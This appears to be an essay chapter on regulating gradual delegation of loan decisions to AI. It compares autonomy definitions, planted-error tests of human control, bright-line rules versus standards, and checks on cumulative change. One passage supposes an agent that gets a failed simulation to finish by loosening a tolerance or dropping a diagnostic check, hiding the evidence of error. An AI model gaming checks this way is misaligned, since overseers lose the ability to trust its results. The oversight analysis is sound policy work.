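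Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise autonomy levels for a different reason. They call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a sliding scale, because in their view a system becomes agentic when its builders put a model in a loop and connect it to tools. A law that covered only Levels 4 and 5 would give Level 3 agents a safe harbour, even though those agents already plan and act in several steps. The criticism is fair, but their alternative would miss the lender's software, which has no loop because it scores a file once and stops, yet may decide nearly every refusal.

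Manheim and Homewood argue that most scales of autonomy have a further weakness, which comes from the model of decision-making behind them. In that model, a person observes, orients herself, decides and acts. The scales focus on deciding and acting, they say, while most of the difficulty lies in orientation, or making sense of the situation. The lender's half-page summary changed how its officers made sense of the situation, but their place on the scale stayed the same.

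### Profiles, mandates and ceilings

Some researchers score a system separately on several dimensions instead of giving it a single number. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds profiles from autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) uses decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without supervision) and accountability (who answers for the result).

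Engin and Hand's account of credit scoring closely resembles the lender's history. Algorithms that firms classified as decision support came to make the decisions as reviewers increasingly deferred to them. Engin and Hand would score a system by what happens in practice, so advice that people rarely override would count as having high authority. They would also watch for thresholds, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. The lender would exceed such a limit, while the thermostat, which runs unsupervised but has no authority over anyone, would not.

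A firm can still split a profile by spreading an increase across its dimensions. Suppose a rule applies at 7 out of 10 on any of three dimensions. It would cover a system that scores 7, 1 and 1 but not one that scores 6, 6 and 6. Adding the scores would fix this case, but people would dispute how to weight them. Engin and Hand also want regulators to adjust thresholds as systems and circumstances change, much as banks relax their lending criteria in good times. They warn against adjusting too often, but thresholds that follow current practice would still have the same weakness as a moving baseline. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, is also weak evidence of lost control.

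Autonomy can also be defined by whether anyone has kept the right to take the task back. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, which is an authorisation they can revoke, and autonomous if nobody does. He separates the mandate from the owner's power to shut the agent down, since a customer may hold the mandate while a vendor holds that power. By this definition the lender's software would never become autonomous, even if the lender dismissed every officer, because the board could always withdraw the mandate. This test is therefore far too weak for a ban on automated refusals.

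Revocation is more useful as a practical test. If the lender had to manage without the software next month, its remaining 43 officer-hours would be enough to read about 170 files at 15 minutes each, and more than 9,800 applicants would have to wait. The board still has the right to take the task back but has lost most of its practical ability to do so.

A declared envelope states in advance what software may do alone. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra fare is at most 200. Anything else goes to a person. An envelope can still be split unless a limit also applies to the whole sequence of actions. For example, an agent that rebooks one trip three times, at an extra 180 each time, adds 540 to the fare without exceeding the cap.

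Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds a ceiling on an agent's authority, declared by a responsible person or organisation. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink when the evidence for trusting it weakens and grow when the evidence improves. A trading agent might lose its permission to trade alone when markets become more volatile than those it was tested in. An order it had already queued under that permission would then fail the last check before execution. Shajari tested the software in one domain, with a simulated broker.

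A ceiling gives the lender a fixed reference point for permissions, and one ceiling can cover products from several suppliers. Its value depends on the wording. If the declared maximum is "the software may refuse with an officer's approval", the 16-second signature satisfies it. A maximum of "the software may summarise but not propose outcomes" would have stopped the handover early. A lender that declares its own ceiling can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient, so a regulator needs to control any limit meant to protect applicants.

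### Influence and reasons

The test in Colorado's law is material influence, which means that an output affected the decision, whether or not a person also took part. This test covers both versions of the lender, provided that an inspector assesses the suppliers' outputs together. It excludes the thermostat only because the law also lists the kinds of decision that count.

As in Colorado, the test applies as soon as software scores applicants, however much of the decision people then hand over to it. This is acceptable for a duty to notify applicants. But a ban based on this test would prevent even a careful officer from using a scoring tool, and would also prohibit many other useful tools.

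"Tracking and tracing" comes from philosophy and asks what a system responds to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted to explain what meaningful human control of weapons would require. They started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is genuinely her own. A system then needs to meet two conditions:

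- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: people can trace each outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use.

Tracking depends on how a system would behave in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An inspector could test the lender in the same way by submitting two copies of an application with a six-month gap in earnings, only one of which includes a letter about parental leave. If the bank's policy is to disregard gaps caused by parental leave, the two decisions should differ, but they probably won't if the software leaves the letter out of its summary.

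Splitting hardly affects this definition. Tracking must hold "no matter how many system levels" separate a person from the effect, so adding a second supplier makes no difference. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control here consists mainly in the system's behaviour varying with its controllers' reasons, and less in a causal link between them. Tracing also requires more than a signature. According to Kozlovski, someone must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it, and arbitrarily naming a safety driver would not be enough. The person needs suitable training and a technical means of acting on her responsibility. An officer with 16 seconds has no such means, though the manager who designed the lending policy might.

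However, the definition permits what many autonomy limits forbid. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, so a lender with no loan officers could meet the definition if its software followed a humane policy and a competent manager answered for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this, since they think high autonomy can and should go together with human control. An applicant may well prefer such a lender to one with exhausted officers, but a legislature that wanted a person to judge each refusal could not rely on this definition.

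Kozlovski raises the further difficulty that reasons do not always favour one answer. A bank might have enough money for only one more loan and two applicants whose cases are strong in different ways. The software will pick one, but an assessor cannot say whether the choice tracked the bank's reasons, because those reasons did not favour one applicant over the other.

### Counting the errors that people reverse

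Counterfactual control, C, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and reverse. Autonomy can then be defined as A = 1 − C, so a system scores 0 if reviewers reverse all its wrong outputs and 1 if they reverse none.

To measure C, a tester needs outputs she knows are wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which deals with AI in scientific work, describes a procedure in which the tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a record of it, and then introduces a single known error. At the lender, a panel of experienced officers could agree that an applicant is sound, and the tester could then make the software propose a refusal. She would put the file in an ordinary queue and hold back the letter so that the test harmed no real applicant.

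Suppose the lender does this with 200 files in the first year and 200 in the third, after it has made all ten changes.

| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers reverse | 150 | 12 |
| Counterfactual control, C | 75% | 6% |
| Autonomy, A | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Refusals with an officer's signature | 100% | 100% |

If the limit is T = 0.5, the lender is within it in the first year and far over it in the third. By then, officers have lost 92 per cent of the control they had at the start. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 69 to 80 per cent in year one and about 3 to 10 per cent in year three.

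Smaller declines would be harder to detect, because a fall from 75 to 70 per cent between two tests of 200 files could easily be chance. If the lender compared each year only with the year before, C could fall five points a year while the lender reported no significant change each time. A comparison with year one would clearly show the loss by the time C reached 60 per cent.

The measure does not depend on how many firms supply the software, because the tester plants the error upstream and checks whether the wrong letter would have gone out. It also works with several layers of review, because the tester measures their combined effect at the end of the process and does not have to guess it. Three officers who each catch 30 per cent of errors would together catch about 66 per cent if they worked independently, but they might catch only about 30 per cent if they all read the same faulty summary.

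Reviewers' confidence and speed cannot replace this count. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of people checking AI agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors with the existing display. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A lender that surveyed its officers after a similar redesign might conclude that control had improved even if the officers were no more accurate.

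Counterfactual control gives the wrong result for the thermostat. If a thermostat in an empty building sticks at 27 degrees, nobody corrects it, so A is 1. Like material influence, the measure therefore needs a list of the outcomes that matter.

| Definition | Lender after ten changes | Two suppliers | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of any human | Within the limit | Within the limit | Over |
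| Levels (Sheridan and Verplank; Feng and colleagues) | Within, as an approver remains | Within | At or near the top level |
| Profiles (Engin and Hand) | Over, if scored by practice | Over, if scored as one system | Within |
| Retained authority (Dias Ferreira) | Within | Within | Within |
| Envelopes and ceilings (Armesto and Kolb; Shajari) | Depends on the declared maximum | The same, if one ceiling covers both | Within |
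| Material influence | Over | Over, if outputs are assessed together | Within, given a list of decisions |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Depends on the software's reasons and on who answers for it | The same | Within |
| Counterfactual control | Over | Over | Within, given a list of decisions |

Only material influence and counterfactual control can give the right verdict in every column without depending on how the firm describes itself. Both definitions need a list of decisions. Only counterfactual control distinguishes ten minutes of reading from 16 seconds. A regulator could use material influence to decide which firms to test and counterfactual control to decide whether those firms have gone too far.

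### Objections to planted errors

Officers may recognise a planted case, or hear that a test is under way, and take more care than usual. The lender can make recognition harder by spreading the cases out, so that 200 among 120,000 applications a year is one in 600. *Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing neutral conditions with an explicit audit, in which reviewers know they are looking for errors. The comparison can help explain a low score. If officers catch 6 per cent in ordinary work and 60 per cent in an audit, they can find the errors but normally don't look for them. If they catch 6 per cent in both, they probably lack the information, time or skill, and telling them to concentrate will not help.

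Testers can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing their outputs does not detect. Officers might therefore catch most planted errors and still miss most real ones, so a high score is weak evidence of control. A low score is still hard to excuse, because people already know about the kinds of errors being planted.

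Instead of planting errors, a firm could record the real ones it discovers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log defects in AI-generated work, how severe they were, how long they took to surface and whether a person had reviewed the work. This suits software, where bugs tend to surface eventually, but works poorly for loans, where wrongful refusals are rarely discovered.

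A firm can also improve its override figures by staging disagreement. The lender might tell officers to reverse a quota of proposals, or ask its supplier to include a few obvious mistakes for them to correct. A tester can detect the quota by planting errors among proposals that she knows to be correct. An officer who reverses three quarters of all proposals at random will catch 75 per cent of the errors but also reverse 75 per cent of the correct proposals. Her score, the first figure minus the second, is zero. An officer who catches 75 per cent of the errors and reverses 5 per cent of the correct proposals scores 70.

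Subtraction does not reveal whether a test is too easy. If the lender chooses the planted errors itself, it can choose absurd ones, such as a refusal for an applicant with a large salary and no debts. An outside body should therefore choose the errors and keep the mix of difficulty the same from year to year, to prevent a lender from using easier tests to hide a decline.

The objection about easy cases is stronger. Suppose that 8,000 of the month's 10,000 files are easy and the software makes errors in 0.1 per cent of them, or 8 files. It makes errors in 10 per cent of the 2,000 hard files, or 200. Officers who skim the easy files and study the hard ones might reverse 5 per cent of the errors in easy files and 80 per cent of those in hard files. They would correct about 160 of the 208 real errors, or 77 per cent. But a tester who planted errors in proportion to the number of files would put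 four fifths of them in easy files and report a C of only 20 per cent.

She can correct for this by planting errors where the software really makes them and giving more weight to the more harmful ones. The officers would then score well, as they should if the rule aims to prevent wrong refusals. But if the rule gives every applicant a right to human judgement, the officers have not met it, because applicants with easy files got no human judgement.

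There is still little evidence that planted errors can measure control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with proxy measures, and a planted error is one such task. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that the method can work for programmers in a practice environment, but not how well the results would predict what loan officers do with real files.

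The defence of skimming also assumes that somebody knows which files are easy. At the lender, the software sorts the files, and it may wrongly classify some as easy because the summary left something out. To check, the lender would have to send a random sample of the "easy" files to officers who have the full documents and 15 minutes to read them.

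## Bright lines, standards and rules on outcomes

A regulator needs only a spreadsheet to count signatures, but she needs trained people and an outside body to plant errors and re-read samples of files. If she supervises several hundred lenders on a small budget, she might reasonably prefer a crude rule she can enforce everywhere to a better one she can enforce at ten firms.

### The case for a bright line

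Supporters of bright lines say that people who want to stop need something definite to point to. An officer who can cite a written prohibition will be taken more seriously than one who complains about losing eight seconds.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained why some limits hold better than others. When enemies who can barely communicate try to keep a war limited, each side has to guess where the other expects it to stop, so both look for limits that stand out, such as a river, an old border or a round number. Similarly, a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

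Poison gas is one of Schelling's examples. The European powers held back from using it against each other in the Second World War, largely without negotiating. "Some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Schelling admitted that other limits might have made sense and been fairer. He also thought that people may respect a limit because, once they break it, they can't be sure of agreeing on a new one in time.

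People need a reason to respect a line, even a clear one. In a passage from a later book, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling wrote that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons, does not by itself explain why the armies held back from using them. Each side could retaliate in kind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed, but it also notes that turn-of-the-century rules on gas failed in wartime. Applicants who are refused a loan can't retaliate against the lender, so a regulator has to penalize lenders that cross the line.

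A line can also be sharp and in the wrong place, as the lender's signature rule was.

### Where delegation to AI could stop

The equivalent of "no gas" would be "no AI", which few organisations would now accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that such treaties work best when outsiders can easily distinguish the forbidden technology and it is not built into many other things. It also cites Coe and Vaynman's finding that inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that they threaten a state's security. AI companies face a commercial version of this problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

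Narrower stopping points may exist for particular kinds of work. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that claims of trust should scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. He contrasts an assistant that can only read and summarise logs with an agent that can alter the inputs of a scientific simulation and submit jobs. Reading and writing differ in kind, and an inspector can check which one the software is allowed to do by looking at its list of permissions. The line between them could therefore be a good stopping point in a computing centre. This line would not help at the lender, where software that could only read files and display proposals could still decide nearly every refusal.

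The law firm Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Training a new model is a large, expensive project, so companies have an obvious point at which to require approval. Self-modification is harder to define. Shajari describes agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory while they work, and a method for later training the resulting improvements into the model itself. If saving a note about a user's preferences counts as self-modification, people will have to give approval constantly, but a rule that exempts small modifications would allow a large change to be made through many small ones. A research director could also approve a successor after reading only a two-page memo written by the current model.

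Delegation to AI in general has no stopping point as natural as a coastline, but rule makers can still make a line prominent. Schelling's examples include a parallel of latitude and a mediator's suggestion, whose main merit may have been that everyone could see them. Similarly, a limit set at half the original review time is easier to defend than one set at 46 per cent. A regulator also depends less on prominence than two armies do, since she can publish any number and fine firms that miss it. Natural stopping points matter most between rival states or companies that answer to no common authority.

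### Deciding in advance or afterwards

People who favour standards doubt that anyone can draw the right line in advance. A legislator who banned automated scoring five years ago might not have thought of software that selects the facts. A standard such as "meaningful human involvement" covers methods invented after it was written.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of when to give a law its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because everyone who wants to comply, and whoever judges the case, has to work out what they mean.

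The better choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law before it goes out of date. Suppose a rule on reviewing loans costs $1 million to write and $100 each time a lender checks a change against it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 each time, mostly for lawyers. The rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 uses, which takes five years if 200 lenders each make one change a year. But if new software makes the rule obsolete after two years, it will have cost $1.04 million, compared with $500,000 for the standard. AI in lending combines fast-changing technology, which favours standards, with large numbers of similar cases, which favour rules.

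Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law's content when they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans. This matters for slicing because a manager planning a small change won't pay for a legal opinion but will look up a numerical limit if there is one.

A standard also costs some firms more than others. Suppose one inspector accepts reviews of three minutes and another insists on six. A cautious lender will keep its reviews at seven minutes, while a bolder one cuts them to three and hopes for the lenient inspector. The cautious lender pays for more than twice as much reading and may lose business to its rival. If the standard depends on what is reasonable for each firm, a lender can also exaggerate its difficulties, because the inspector doesn't know its actual costs.

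Firms may meet a standard on paper without exercising the judgement it requires. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, warns that human participation can become a compliance exercise. The lender might add a box that reads "I have considered all the relevant information", which an officer could tick in two of her 16 seconds, and the lender's software could draft her reasons.

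Rules can produce the same paperwork. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for specifying processes in such detail that compliance becomes box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a firm tested its system and completed the documents without learning whether either made the system safer. A standard at least allows an inspector to examine more than the documents.

Enforcing a standard requires evidence, but Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the firm that does it. What a firm discovers for one regulator can become evidence for another, and a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A lender may therefore prefer not to time its officers' reviews, since the records could be used against it. This is a good argument for combining standards with bright-line rules. The limit itself could be a standard, and a bright-line rule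 could require every lender to record review times from the first day.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule fixed in advance can be more detailed than "a person must sign". A regulator could require that officers see the full file, spend at least half the original review time on it and pass a yearly test with planted errors. Such a rule would take more work to write, but it would stop several kinds of slicing that a signature rule permits.

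*From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specific requirements for advanced AI should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A legislature could require that people be able to change loan refusals, and leave the review times and test methods to a regulator who can revise them. This keeps the statute from going out of date, but a regulator who revises the review times to match what most lenders now do is using a moving baseline.

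### Regulating harm instead of autonomy

Another view is that the law should regulate outcomes rather than autonomy and let firms decide how to divide work between people and AI, because a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant just as much when a human officer makes it. Katten suggests that regulators identify conduct that must not occur and let each firm show how its controls prevent it, because technical rules quickly fall behind a technology that improves itself.

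Such a law gives nobody a reason to slice. A lender that owes compensation for every wrongful refusal owes the same amount whether software took over in one step or ten. The law also rules out the excuse that no human made the decision. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument, holding that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

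Someone still has to decide how good the results must be. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. They suggest that experienced people could judge whether it does, much as doctors judge other doctors. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already takes this approach by requiring the principles for approving self-driving vehicles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

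Duties to achieve an outcome are less strict in practice than they appear. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm that follows regulators' published guidance can often limit its responsibility to fixing the problem for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because no system of governance prevents every failure. The duty becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. An inspector must then examine how the firm supervises its software again.

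Liability leaves a similar gap between the firm that bears it and the software that acts. DeBardeleben observes that a human operator knows, before she acts, that misconduct could end her career. Software has no career, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only through the people who deploy it. They have to turn the threat of liability into permissions, monitoring and reviews before the software acts. Otherwise, he says, liability arrives mainly "as a postmortem fact".

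Katten and FedScoop both call for named people with the power to suspend a system. American broker-dealers already have to name individuals who supervise the automated systems they use, and Britain makes certain senior staff of financial firms personally responsible. Naming a manager would help with slicing if that one person answered for the entire path from application to letter, because ten small changes would no longer be split among ten managers. But Reed and colleagues cite an argument that a responsible person needs knowledge and control at the same time, and a supplier may hold either one. A named manager without them would be in the same position as the officer who takes the blame, only more senior. A manager who starts after the sixth change may also treat 1 minute and 19 seconds as normal, unless her predecessor has to hand over the original figures.

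People can lose control of an AI long before anyone is hurt, which is the hardest problem for every approach based on harm. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but this would remove the evidence that something was wrong with the physics.

At the lender, the figures might improve for years. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 300 sound applicants a month and the software that replaces them wrongly refuses only 200. Over five years, the software prevents 6,000 wrongful refusals. Then a recession brings unfamiliar applicants, and the software wrongly refuses 1,500 a month, while officers would still have refused 300. If the lender can have officers deciding applications again within three months, there are 3,600 extra wrongful refusals, and applicants are still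 better off overall. If it needs 18 months to hire and train people, there are 21,600 extra, more than three times the number the software had prevented.

In this example, the break-even point is five months. A rule on harm would have allowed the software throughout the first five years, when the lender could still have kept enough officers to recover in time. Defenders of such a rule can reply that the lender should foresee having to pay compensation and keep those officers. Some lenders would, but managers may have moved on by the time the recession arrives, and a firm can't pay more compensation than it has money for.

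### Earning trust in small steps

There is also a good case for gradual delegation. People usually give a new colleague small tasks first, watch the results and extend her authority if she does well. Early mistakes affect few people and are easy to correct. If the law treated every gradual transfer of authority as suspect, organisations would have to choose between delegating nothing and delegating everything at once, which is more dangerous than delegating gradually.

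More human review is not always better. Suppose, for illustration, that software decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 2 per cent of them, or 200, wrong. Reviewers correct half of those errors but also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. The total rises from 200 to 394. If the software had got 20 per cent wrong, the same reviewers would have cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,240. Review that once reduced errors can therefore add to them as the software improves, even if the reviewers are as good as before. A lender making this argument would have to measure both kinds of mistake. The argument also doesn't address an applicant who wants a person to judge her case for reasons other than accuracy.

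This kind of delegation differs from slicing because the lender could have made its plans openly. Suppose it tells the regulator that it wants software to decide loans below $1,000 alone, and that officers will decide the rest. The lender starts with loans below $250. Each quarter it may raise the limit by $250, but only if the software's decisions agree closely enough with those of a panel of experienced officers on 300 sampled files. It needs fresh approval to go above $1,000. Twice a year, officers decide a week's small loans without the software.

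This plan would break the rule against fully automated refusals, so the lender must ask for a rule change before starting. The regulator can then judge the final arrangement as a whole, which she never could when the lender made ten separate changes. A lender that declared full automation as its goal would at least have given her the chance to refuse.

The evidence at each step must be able to stop the programme, so the lender and regulator should agree beforehand on a result that counts as failure. The lender based its actual changes on evidence that the software saved time, and hardly any result could have counted against them. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies to present conditions. Test results from a period of low unemployment may be sound but still be weak evidence about applicants in a recession.

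His scheme allows an agent's authority to shrink as well as grow, but at the lender, review time fell ten times and never rose. A long run of changes in one direction doesn't prove salami-slicing, since the software may have kept improving, but it is a good reason to ask what would have made the lender lengthen reviews again.

A determined slicer could imitate most of this plan by choosing easy test files and applying for a higher ceiling every year. The twice-yearly week without software is harder to fake, because applicants and inspectors can see whether the decisions come out on time.

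### Checks on cumulative change

Three checks would have helped with the lender's original ten changes. The hours below are rough assumptions for a firm of its size that makes three changes a year.

| Check | Hours a year | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative change log | 12 | Small cuts that add up, including cuts by different departments | Lost skill, and anything nobody measured |
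| Permission that expires after a year | 100 | Arrangements that continue only because nobody has questioned them | Renewals that people approve without thinking |
| Quarterly drill on 50 full files without the software | 50 | Lost skill and documents that officers can no longer reach | Careless review on ordinary days |

A cumulative log records every change against a fixed baseline, so its second entry would have shown that review time had fallen by 56 per cent. The log should cover tools from every supplier. Keeping it takes little effort, but it is useful only if somebody reads it.

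People can't keep such a log by hand for agents that act thousands of times an hour. Reed and colleagues think oversight will have to happen while such systems run, and that only automation makes this possible. They cite a recommendation that Britain's financial regulator develop AI agents to help it supervise firms. The regulator would then be delegating part of its judgement, and would need a record of how much of that judgement its staff exercised before.

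If a permission expires each year unless it is renewed, the lender must regularly justify the whole arrangement, and the regulator no longer has to decide whether each slice is worth stopping. But a missed deadline could leave thousands of applicants waiting, so lenders will press for automatic renewal, which would free them from having to justify the arrangement.

The quarterly drill tests skill. It also gives the lender 200 decisions a year to compare with the software's, which may reveal errors that no customer has reported. Testing capacity would be much more demanding, because reading one working day's applications in full would take about 125 hours, almost three times what the lender's officers now have for a month.

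The three checks in the table would together take 162 hours a year, about 0.5 per cent of the 29,000 hours that the lender saves. Keeping enough people to take the work back would require far more hours. To be able to handle even a fifth of its applications without software, the lender would need about 500 officer-hours a month, which is equivalent to three full-time jobs and a fifth of the saving. It could recover some of that time by giving those officers other useful work, such as the hardest files, as long as they kept in practice.

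Lenders will be tempted to adopt the cheap checks and skip this expense, but an expiring permission is a much weaker limit once nobody can do the work without the software. A board choosing between renewing the permission and leaving nearly 10,000 applicants a month without an answer will renew it, whatever the log shows.
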